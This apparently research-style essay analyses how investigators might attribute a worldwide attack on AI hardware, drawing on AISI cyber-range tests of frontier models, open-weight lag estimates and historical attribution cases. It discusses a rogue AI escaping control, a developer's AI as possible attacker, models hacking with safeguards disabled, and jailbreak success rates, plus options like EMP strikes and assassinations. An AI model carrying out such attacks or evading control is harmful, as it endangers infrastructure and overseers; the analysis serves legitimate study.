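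### Physical and nuclear force

Iran, which has no leading AI developer, used drones to put large data centres out of action in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that a drone landing near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Kahn (2026) described the resulting outages in banking and payments, and pointed out that the cloud depends on physical buildings at known locations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Iran confirmed that it had chosen the targets.

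Attacking every site in the world would be a much larger task than attacking three sites in two nearby countries. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do quickly and on its own against an AI that had escaped control and spread worldwide. He left out strikes on data centres and power plants because they seemed too difficult to scale up to the whole world, though he called his examination of them cursory.

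Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was thinking about a single target country. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists what China might do if it feared that the United States was about to build superintelligence alone. In order of severity, its options are:

1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
2. sabotage that nobody can trace to China, for example by criminals hired inside the United States
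3. frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
4. conventional missile strikes on data centres and the electricity grid
5. tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
6. nuclear detonations high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics of all kinds across the continent

None of these requires advanced AI, though the first would benefit from it. Delaney thinks China is much less likely to use the options near the bottom. If China expected to lose nearly all its power, he gives about a 60% chance that it would do enough to delay American AI by at least six months. A six-month delay in one country is a much smaller goal than a worldwide shutdown, and the only option he describes as unattributed is also one of the most limited. Even a conventional missile strike would be hard to pass off as minor because, according to Delaney, China apparently can't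 launch its long-range missiles in a way that the United States would know was non-nuclear.

The last option comes closest to reaching the whole world, but Delaney and Vermeer disagree about how close. Delaney writes that a small number of detonations would probably cause very widespread damage and set AI back by years. Vermeer calculates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. He adds that ordinary building materials weaken the pulse a good deal, that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded, and that nobody can find out how much damage the attack would do without trying it.

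Part of the disagreement is about what gets damaged. Delaney counts damage to the electricity grid as well as to the electronics, and Vermeer agrees that the grid might be vulnerable. A few detonations might therefore leave data centres without power while many of the chips inside survived. That could stop AI development in one country for a long time, but whoever restored the power would be able to use the surviving chips.

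An attacker who used nuclear weapons this way could not expect to stay hidden. Vermeer warns that the attack would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war, and nuclear-armed states might respond in kind. Their early-warning systems are designed to detect launches and work out where they came from. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but only Russia, the United States, China and perhaps France and Britain have enough warheads and long-range missiles for an attack on the scale Vermeer describes.

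Russia is on that list but has no leading AI developer. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it has no other way to compete in AI. The original claim therefore holds only if a nuclear attack would fail to disable the world's AI hardware or Russia would never try one.

It would be much simpler for the United States to order Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to turn their machines off. If they obeyed, most of the world's AI computing power would go offline without any hacking or bombing, and everybody would know who had given the order.

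### Technology that does not exist yet

Yudkowsky's hypothetical GPU-melting nanomachines would reach isolated sites, every chip family and chips stored in warehouses. They need extremely advanced AI only because he set up the example that way.

Vermeer's paper also includes the speculative option of using specialised AI tools to find and attack a rogue AI. He thinks these tools would be more precise than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but that people might lose control of them. They would be designed to fight an AI, and he does not suggest they could destroy the world's chips.

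Even an attack that used a new technology might not have come from an AI laboratory. The attacker would have to manufacture and test the first machines, and the company with the best model may have no suitable factory. A state with a slightly weaker model and much better industrial facilities might build them first. Investigators could search for the factory, but only if they knew what kind to look for.

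### Reach and exposure

Physical force takes two rows in the table because conventional and nuclear attacks differ so much in reach.

| Route | Suspect set | Worldwide reach | How visible the author would be | Does the capability inference hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attack on software | Many actors for a partial attack; for a nearly total one, leading developers, their host states, perhaps another major power, and anyone with a stolen model | Untested | Possibly hidden | Plausibly, if almost everything fails |
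| Supplier or insider | The supplier's staff, intruders in its systems, governments able to compel it | Limited to that supplier's customers | Supplier exposed quickly; the person behind it less so | No, because access matters more than skill |
| Conventional force | Many states, each mostly within its own region | Very unlikely | Obvious in most cases | No |
| Nuclear detonations | About five states, including Russia | Uncertain even with more than 100 detonations | Obvious | No |
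| Technology that does not exist yet | Unknown | Assumed | Unknown | Only by assumption |

Attackers without frontier AI (AI at or near the limit of what anyone has built) may be able to do enormous damage to AI hardware, but the methods open to them either can't reach all of it or would reveal who used them. This supports a modified version of the original claim. If nearly all the world's AI hardware failed and investigators found no missile tracks and no common supplier, a leading developer or its host state would be a strong suspect by elimination.

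The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Nuclear launches are very hard to hide, and the Iranian strikes fit the view that conventional force is regional and visible, although they are only one case. The limit on how much hardware one supplier could disable is inferred from market shares and an accident with Windows software. That limit might not hold if several chip families depended on one company further up the supply chain. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all use the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, though that alone doesn't show that anyone there could disable finished chips. The claim that frontier AI would make a complete remote attack possible is the least certain, because nobody has tried one.

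A major state could also combine routes. It might hack most sites, recruit insiders at a few suppliers and send saboteurs to the isolated clusters, which would let it reach more of the world's hardware than any one route would. This is probably the best approach for a state without the most advanced AI. Each extra route would involve more people who might talk and leave more evidence that might survive, but a state that had planned for years could accept some of that risk.

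To identify the attacker by elimination, investigators would also need help from the suspects. They would need records from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft to rule out an insider, and access to Huawei's sites to rule out a Chinese operation, but any of these companies could refuse.

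## Test results on who holds frontier capability and for how long

If investigators had ruled out missiles and a shared supplier, the most likely remaining explanation would be a hacking campaign run by AI. They would then want to know how many actors had a good enough model. Nobody has tested an AI on anything resembling all the world's data centres, but government institutes test how well leading models break into practice networks. They also measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the leading ones. These results give a rough idea of how many suspects there would be and how fast that number would grow.

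### Breaking into practice networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI models can practise attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives a model a foothold in the network and counts how many steps of the attack it completes. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

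AISI has since built harder ranges, and the hardest is Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak route planted by AISI for the models to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

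The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing this kind of work, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Even so, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the people who built the range had expected it to hold for a lot longer.

OpenAI had already concluded that GPT-6 Astra was unusually dangerous. On September 1, 2026, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company gave a model its "Critical" cybersecurity rating for the first time. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

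- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the user's computer as soon as the user opened a web page. In the operating system, it started from an account with no special rights and gained full control.

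OpenAI restricted who could use these abilities. A small group of testers would get them first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Everyone else would get Astra with its safeguards on.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reached a more reserved conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It found that Astra consistently exploited serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but wrote that these abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". Whether Astra can successfully attack hardened targets matters here, though, because the owners of large AI clusters have more reason than most companies to harden them.

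### How quickly other models catch up

The best public evidence on the lag is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 required more than ten years in the field. AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, mostly ten times each.

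The strongest open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models of February 2026, a lag of four months. On the range, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI trusts the range comparison less because it has only a few ranges. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

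Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months between January and May 2026 on its general index of AI ability, which covers much more than hacking. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives 5.7 months on hacking tasks for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind overall, while AISI put the same model five months behind on its short hacking tasks. A range of four to eight months therefore seems fair, though the figure depends a good deal on the test.

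All these figures describe how long open-weight models took to match fairly ordinary progress. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, improved on earlier models by some of the largest margins AISI had measured. AISI warned that its study could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. AISI also finished the study before anyone had tested Astra, which made another jump.

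In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and announced that it would publish the weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, within days. UK AISI and CAISI reported in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

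But Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the leading models. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. The two institutes also tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

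Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar pattern on the CyScenarioBench test. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of the test in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by the summer. The best closed models still had a clear advantage in long operations where the attacker has to recover from setbacks.

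Open-weight models may first succeed at a task within a few months of the leading model but take much longer to do it reliably. An attacker who wants to disable every large cluster in the world needs that reliability, so the relevant lag is probably longer than the headline figures, though nobody has measured it.

### From a few suspects to many

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one should match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag would put the date in mid-July. If an attack required an AI this capable, far fewer actors could have carried it out in December 2026 than a year later.

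Rival closed developers catch up with the leader sooner. GPT-5.5 came out within weeks of AISI's first report on Mythos Preview and completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. By August 2026, four publicly available closed models had completed it. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other companies' models, so its figures don't show that only OpenAI has this capability. The separate cryptography findings at Anthropic and OpenAI are another reason to doubt that any such lead lasts long.

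Google and Meta probably belong on a cautious investigator's list too. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as exposed passwords, so this is weak evidence that all four companies could carry out an attack on a worldwide scale.

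All four companies are American. If one of them carried out the attack, a foreign government that could not tell which one would still know that the United States had jurisdiction over it. Investigators might therefore identify the host state more easily than the company during the first few months after a new ability appears.

The earlier illustrative calculation shows how much this spread would matter. The first column of figures below repeats its result, with the leading developer's two rows added together. The next column raises the chance of finding signs of an exceptional AI in the second developer's row to 0.5, the same as the leader's. The last column also raises it to 0.5 for the rival state and the supplier or insider, as if all of them could download an equally good model.

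| Explanation | Only the leader has the ability | A second developer has it too | Anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer or its AI | 73% | 51% | 22% |
| Second developer | 11% | 38% | 17% |
| Rival state | 13% | 9% | 39% |
| Supplier or insider | 3% | 2% | 22% |
| Accident | 0.1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Once everyone can download the ability, the leader's share ends at 22%, close to the 20% it was before investigators found anything, and the rival state is again the most likely culprit. The attack in the last column differs from the one in the first only in its date.

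### Suspects who are hard to count

These estimates compare models that companies have released or at least shown to a government. Developers have stronger models before they release or share them. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, about a week before the public could use it. OpenAI's staff must have had it for longer.

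An ability can also appear without any new product. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic supplied under the same name, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed another range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. An outsider tracking only model names and release dates would have missed the change.

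This secrecy means the leader has sole possession for longer than outsiders can see, which supports the capability inference. It also makes the list of suspects less reliable, because a second developer, or a state laboratory that never publishes, could have an unreleased model just as good.

Some governments can use a leading model without having built it. AISI, part of a British government department, had GPT-6.2 Astra before launch with the safeguards off. British officials therefore briefly had the use of an ability that the original claim limits to leading developers and the state that hosts the American companies. If the model ran on OpenAI's servers during the tests, as seems likely, OpenAI would have records of what AISI did with it. Nobody has a reason to suspect AISI, but each trusted tester adds people whom investigators would need to rule out.

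Criminals get access in less official ways. The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 and blamed it largely on hacking software combined with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. (An API lets other people's programs use a company's model.) The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, so their attacks showed nothing close to Astra's best abilities. OpenAI wrote that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves about one attempt in twelve for OpenAI's other safeguards to catch.

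The lag figures also leave out stolen models, since a thief would have no lag and every reason not to publish. A stolen model could fit on a portable drive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers set in training), according to Forkast, so it would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. OpenAI does not say how big Astra is, but even a file several times that size would be small enough to carry out of a building.

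Copying a model by training on its answers has so far looked less effective. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If he is right, Moonshot's Kimi K3 still fell far short of the originals, failing all 41 of the browser attacks that the leading models completed about half the time.

On these figures, the computing power needed to attack many targets shortens the list of possible attackers less than one might expect. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, breaking into one network for each of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's public database would come to about $14,000. Real data centres would be much harder to break into, and the database is far from complete. But even at a thousand times the price per site, the total would be about $14 million, which any serious intelligence agency could pay.

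Running a downloaded model takes some hardware, but not an enormous amount. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would need about 35 Nvidia H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory.

More computing power can also partly make up for a weaker model. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model from February 2026, had an even chance of completing hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When the model was allowed 10 million tokens for each task it had failed, that rose to 10.5 hours. According to the same source, the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the extra tokens had about the same effect as ten months of ordinary progress.

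That is longer than most estimates of the open-weight lag, and a state with plenty of chips might use them to close the gap. The leader could also use more tokens, and AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from larger token budgets, which suggests the leader would get more out of the same number of tokens.

### From one network to every data centre

A model that can break into one undefended practice network in 15 hours might still be unable to disable the world's AI hardware. AISI did not test whether the Astra models could get into a real AI cluster from outside, reach the machines that control its chips, or do lasting damage there.

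Twelve successes in twelve runs also give investigators weaker evidence of reliability than they seem to. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could be as low as 78%. At that rate, an attacker who tried each of 86 similar sites once would leave about 19 running. The attacker could try again, but a failed attempt might alert the owner, who might warn everybody else. The results at different sites would not be independent either. A company such as Amazon or Google probably guards its data centres in similar ways, so an attacker might get into nearly all of one company's sites and none of another's.

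The scores can also understate what a model can do. When a model succeeds every time, the testers learn that the range is too easy for it, but not by how much. AISI also limits how many tokens a model may use on The Last Ones, and expects that recent models would do better without that limit. Investigators who relied on published scores could therefore rule out a developer that was capable of the attack.

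Irregular's scores may be the most relevant to an attacker who wants to remain unknown. The average success rate at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. On Irregular's evasion challenges, which presumably measure how well a model avoids detection, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%. These results come from one company's test of two models, but if AI is improving faster at breaking in than at hiding, the first AI able to attack every data centre might also leave a good deal of evidence in them.

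## Earlier attacks and tests judged by the capability they showed

Nobody has ever disabled the world's AI hardware, so investigators can learn only from smaller cases. Since 1949, governments, security companies and journalists have repeatedly inferred who was behind an act from what it must have required, and in most of these cases enough came out later to check their answers. Some of the answers were right, and most of the mistakes made the list of suspects too short.

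### The Soviet bomb and the Vela flash

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949, and did not announce it. Five days later an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. Other flights collected more, and chemists identified products of nuclear fission and used their proportions to estimate when the explosion had happened. Meteorologists traced the air back to Soviet territory. A panel of scientists that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, agreed that the source was a bomb, and President Truman announced the explosion on September 23.

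This is about as strong as an inference from capability can be. The dust showed that somebody had set off a nuclear explosion, and building a bomb takes years of work in very large factories. Apart from the United States, only the Soviet Union could plausibly have done it. Britain, the next country to succeed, did so three years later.

American intelligence had nevertheless badly underestimated the Soviet Union's ability. A CIA estimate dated September 20, more than two weeks after the plane made its discovery, still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. An analyst who trusted that estimate would have ruled out the country responsible. Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, preferred to think that a reactor had blown up. Investigators still correctly identified the Soviet Union because of the wind and the lack of any other candidate, even though the premise that they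 knew who had the ability was false.

Theft was part of the explanation. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the wartime laboratory, had passed the bomb's design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Estimates of how long Soviet scientists would need to invent a bomb therefore didn't show how soon they could build one. Analysts could easily make the same mistake about a rival AI laboratory, because its own research might reveal very little about what it had stolen.

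Thirty years later, the Americans got a less clear answer despite having a better instrument. On September 22, 1979, one of their Vela satellites recorded a double flash of light over the ocean between southern Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the air produces this pattern because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Vela satellites had recorded it 41 times before, each time from a nuclear test. Very few countries could have been testing there, and suspicion fell on South Africa, Israel, or the two working together.

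The list has hardly changed since, and there is still no official finding. A White House panel under Jack Ruina, an engineer at MIT, concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion. The satellite's two light sensors had disagreed in a way unusual for a nuclear test, and search planes had found no debris. The panel thought a tiny meteoroid might have hit the satellite and knocked off fragments that reflected sunlight. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Naval Research Laboratory thought it was a bomb, the laboratory partly because of underwater sound recordings. In February 1980, President Carter wrote in his diary that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test. South Africa later gave up six bombs and denied having tested any. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

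The Vela investigation stalled before anyone could make much use of the short list, because the experts could not agree that a bomb had gone off. Nobody would doubt that the world's AI chips had failed, but experts might still disagree about what capability the attack had required. If the only sign of an exceptional AI was a contested reading of some damaged log files, some experts could blame such an AI and others a lucky team with ordinary malware, and neither group might ever convince the other. The government with the best data might also be happy to leave the question unresolved. A confirmed Israeli test would have been very awkward for an administration that had made stopping the spread of nuclear weapons a priority, and a confirmed American attack on the world's computers would be much more awkward.

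### Solar Sunrise and the word "sophisticated"

In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq over its obstruction of United Nations weapons inspectors, intruders broke into unclassified computers at American military bases. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen. Officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment of American forces. Officials named the investigation Solar Sunrise after Solaris, the operating system the intruders had exploited.

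Within the month, the FBI had traced the intrusions to two teenagers in northern California. Their mentor was Ehud Tenenbaum, an 18-year-old Israeli. The intrusions used a well-known flaw that already had a fix.

The attack required only the skill of a keen hobbyist, so an enormous number of people could have carried it out. Officials had instead judged it by its timing and the importance of its targets, and had assumed that only a military opponent could threaten a military deployment. Iraq had a motive, and the attack's route through the Gulf seemed to implicate it, but the route was a coincidence.

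Ben Buchanan, who co-wrote *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, thinks people make this sort of mistake all the time. *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, which he wrote for the Belfer Center in 2017, explains why. One of his examples is TalkTalk, a British telecommunications company that suffered several breaches in 2015 and called one of them "sophisticated and coordinated". Police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old over at least one of the breaches. The intruders had used SQL injection, an old trick in which the attacker types database commands into a form on a website, and basic precautions would have stopped it.

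Buchanan argues that victims have good reasons to exaggerate their attackers' skill. A company that must tell its customers about a breach would rather blame a skilled attacker than admit its own neglect. An insurance claim is also more credible if the breach was beyond the company's control. Security firms get more attention for finding an impressive attacker than an ordinary one. Success is also a poor measure of skill, since basic methods often work and advanced ones sometimes fail.

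All these incentives would apply to the owner of a wrecked AI cluster, with far more money at stake. A cloud company that had left an administrator's password exposed would much rather its customers believed that no human could have broken in. Investigators would probably hear from dozens of such companies at once, all describing a superhuman attacker, and should discount these accounts heavily until they have examined the machines.

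To judge an operation properly, Buchanan borrows a framework from David Aitel, a former hacker for the NSA. It scores six things:

- where the attackers got their tools
- how they used them
- how their malicious code communicated
- how much they tested
- how well their access survived attempts to remove it
- how well they kept one operation from exposing another

Buchanan also judges attackers by their speed, their mistakes and the scope of their mission. A fast, ambitious operation with few mistakes probably comes from an experienced group.

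A strike on all AI hardware would get the highest possible mark for scope, but its speed would be weaker evidence of the attacker's skill than it would have been in 2017. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK's hardest practice network in as little as five hours, and the person who started it need not have had any experience. Mistakes are also harder to interpret, because an AI agent can be extremely quick and still make mistakes no professional would. An investigator using a framework designed for human hackers could easily misjudge who, or what, was behind the attack.

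Buchanan also complains that people confuse a capable attacker with a capable-looking attack. A capable attacker may practice what he calls the conservation of sophistication, using the least advanced tool that will do the job. Public tools are cheap, save on training, and make attribution harder. Attackers have reason to save their advanced tools, because a defender who finds one can look for it elsewhere. The Equation Group, which is quite likely part of the NSA, could hide malicious code in the built-in software of hard drives from twelve manufacturers, where wiping the drive would not remove it. Researchers believe the group used this ability just five times.

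Buchanan's own paper contains the best reply to his critique. Attackers can use simple tools on soft targets, but he expects hard targets to require advanced ones, so sophistication becomes a proxy for effectiveness against hard targets. A leading developer could hide its ability by attacking crudely, but it would then presumably miss much of the hardware. An attacker that disabled all of it, including isolated sites with competent defenders, would have had little room to rely on simple tools. The critique therefore applies much more strongly to partial attacks, where the simple tools used could belong to almost anybody.

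### Stuxnet before and after 2012

Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, is the best-known case in which people correctly guessed who was behind an attack from the capability it showed. Rid and Buchanan explained why few could have built it, but only in 2014, when its origin was already public. Guesses made before that disclosure are a fairer test of this kind of reasoning.

Ralph Langner, a German consultant on industrial control systems who had analyzed the worm's code, said in a March 2011 talk that he believed Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, was involved, but that the United States was the leading force because it was the only cyber superpower. He inferred the American role from capability alone, more than a year before reporting confirmed it.

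Many people disagreed at the time. Gadi Evron, an Israeli security specialist, accepted in *Stuxnet: An Amateur's Weapon* (2010) that the worm was advanced and expensive. But it had spread to tens of thousands of computers in countries including Germany and the United States, and it had stayed in use after Microsoft fixed one of the flaws it relied on. Evron thought that no military or intelligence organisation would be so careless. He also doubted that Israel or the United States would spend so much to delay Iran by a reported three months. He suggested that the attacker might instead be a business rival of Siemens (which made the industrial software), criminals seeking a ransom, or even Iran itself.

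He was right about the carelessness but drew the wrong conclusion from it. According to Buchanan, even the best operators have limited time and money, and Stuxnet's makers seem to have put theirs into testing rather than secrecy. So investigators can infer less about an attacker's overall ability from a mistake than they might think. A leading AI developer that had spent a year making sure its attack would work on five families of chips could plausibly still leave a careless mistake in a log.

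Defense One's *Those behind Stuxnet attack may not be who we think they are* raised a different doubt in 2011. It agreed that the countries people had accused, China, Israel, Britain and the United States, could all have built the worm, but they also all knew how to disguise their work. When pressed for evidence, analysts mostly cited motive instead. The article predicted that nobody would find out who did it any time soon.

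In June 2012, David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel were behind the Stuxnet worm, citing officials who knew about the programme. He wrote that the operation began under President George W. Bush with Israeli participation, and that President Obama continued it after the worm had escaped onto computers around the world. Fidler (2012), in *Stuxnet's origins decoded*, wrote that Sanger's reporting solved the attribution question.

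That same month Lincoln Daily News carried an Associated Press story in which Mikko Hypponen, of the Finnish security company F-Secure, also argued that the United States and Israel were behind Stuxnet. He said very few organisations would attempt something so complex. Stuxnet also required detailed knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme, which he argued must have come from traditional spying, and only those two countries had both the means and the motive to get it. Hypponen may already have read Sanger, so this hardly counts as a prediction. His argument is still better than one from complexity alone, because far fewer groups have both skilled programmers and informants inside an Iranian uranium plant than have skilled programmers alone.

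In the same story Rebecca Bace, who had worked at the NSA for 12 years, said that you "don't have to be a nation-state" to build a threat at that level. She was apparently talking about Flame, a simpler spying program found in the Middle East. Later that June the *Washington Post* reported that Flame was American and Israeli too. A private group could perhaps have written Flame, but an investigator who stopped at that conclusion would not have learned that two governments did.

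The argument from special knowledge applies only partly to AI hardware. To attack every site, the attackers would need to know how Google's own chips work, which clusters have no outside connection, and where the smuggled ones are. Much of that information would have to come from insiders or spies, and a state with a large intelligence service is better placed to collect it than a private laboratory with a brilliant model. If the attackers had evidently known where the smuggled clusters in China were, investigators should suspect a government before a company. The exception would be if a model were good enough at hacking to obtain this information without such help.

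### Whether sophistication is worth anything

The year after Sanger's story, Guitton and Korzak (2013) wrote in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution* that, contrary to what some people had suggested, the sophistication of an attack may not be enough to determine where it came from. Guitton went further in slides for a talk at Swiss Cyber Storm (2017), a security conference, listing sophistication among the misleading criteria for deciding whether a state had sponsored an attack. The others were the geopolitical context, the attacker's apparent origin, the political character of the victim, the scale of the attack, and who benefited.

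This would make it harder to identify who carried out a worldwide strike on chips, because investigators would at first have little else to go on besides the attack's sophistication, its scale and who benefited. In Solar Sunrise, at least three of Guitton's criteria misled people at the same time: the context was a looming war, the victim was the American military, and some of the traffic came from the Gulf.

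Stuxnet's sophistication didn't identify its makers by itself, but it ruled out most of the world's hackers and left a group that included the makers. Canfil gives another example, the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee during the 2016 American election campaign. CrowdStrike estimated that the intruders had been inside the committee's computers for more than a year. Their sophistication suggested a foreign intelligence service rather than ordinary activists, and CrowdStrike also recognised the tools of two known Russian groups, so nobody had to rely on sophistication alone. In 2018 American prosecutors charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking.

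In terms of Bayes' rule, Guitton and Korzak warn against treating a likelihood as proof of who did it. Evidence of high ability should raise the probability that a capable suspect is responsible, by an amount that depends on how many others are capable and how often they choose to show it. Guitton's position seems compatible with this. According to a review of his book *Inside the Enemy's Computer*, he treats attribution as a matter of degree that changes as evidence comes in, and rejects classing cases as simply solved or unsolved.

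The criterion was also meant to help analysts of ordinary attacks tell whether any state was involved. After an attack on the world's AI chips, they would need to know which of perhaps four American companies and a few governments was responsible. Finding that the attacker was very capable would help show that a state was involved in an ordinary attack, but it might not narrow this list, because every suspect on it might be that capable.

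### How many people it took to blow up a pipeline

On September 26, 2022, explosions wrecked three of the four pipes of Nord Stream 1 and 2, which Russia had built to carry gas to Germany under the Baltic Sea. International observers first blamed Moscow, while Russia has accused American and British intelligence, according to ABC News' *A former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over sabotage of Nord Stream* (2026).

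Investigators also thought that the Nord Stream attack took a state's resources. In April 2023 The Independent quoted Mats Ljungqvist, the Swedish prosecutor, as saying that his main theory was that a state was responsible, because of the resources and skills involved. He did not rule out others, but thought very few companies or groups could have done it. He also said that the type of explosive excluded "a very large number of actors", as reported in Marine Technology News' *Swedish Prosecutor Believes State Actor Behind Nord Stream Pipeline Blasts*. Sweden's inquiry ended without naming anyone. The Swedish Prosecution Authority explained in *The prosecutor closes the Swedish investigation concerning gross sabotage against Nord Stream* that Sweden had no jurisdiction because nothing connected Sweden or its citizens to the attack.

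German investigators traced the attack on the Nord Stream pipelines to a sailing yacht, the *Andromeda*. *StB 60/25* (2025), a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) on whether a suspect should stay in custody, describes their case. In their account, seven people had boarded the yacht on the island of Rügen by September 8: a coordinator, a skipper, an explosives expert and four deep-sea divers. They sailed to the waters around the Danish island of Bornholm, dived 70 to 80 metres, and fixed four bombs with timers to the pipes. Prosecutors estimated that each bomb weighed between 14 and 27 kilograms, for a total of 56 to 108 kilograms, which is at most about the weight of one large adult.

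If this account is right, the attack required neither a submarine nor a navy. Ranking suspects by their strength in the Baltic would have put Ukraine, which has no coast there, near the bottom.

The BGH also found it highly probable that a foreign state had ordered and directed the attack, partly because of the capability the attackers showed. The court cited the military explosives (RDX and HMX), the use of real identity documents with false details, the training and expertise the job required, and the apparently political aim of cutting off Russian gas. In July 2026, prosecutors said the suspect and six accomplices had acted on the orders of Ukrainian state authorities (Ford, 2026, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*). Some German media reports had said he had seven accomplices. President Zelenskyy denies that Ukraine was involved.

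Ljungqvist may therefore have been right that a state was behind the attack, though it was wrong to take "a state's means" to be warships. Investigators could not have told Ukraine from Russia or the United States by ability alone, because all three could put seven trained people on a boat.

What led to an individual suspect was mostly ordinary police work:

- The middleman who rented the yacht insisted that it have no automatic tracking system, and nobody came back for the deposit.
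- Polish border guards checked the crew in a harbour and saw forged Bulgarian identity cards.
- Border records showed when one of the men had crossed between Poland and Ukraine, and under what false name.
- An expert matched the photograph in his forged passport to the one in a passport that was almost certainly genuine.
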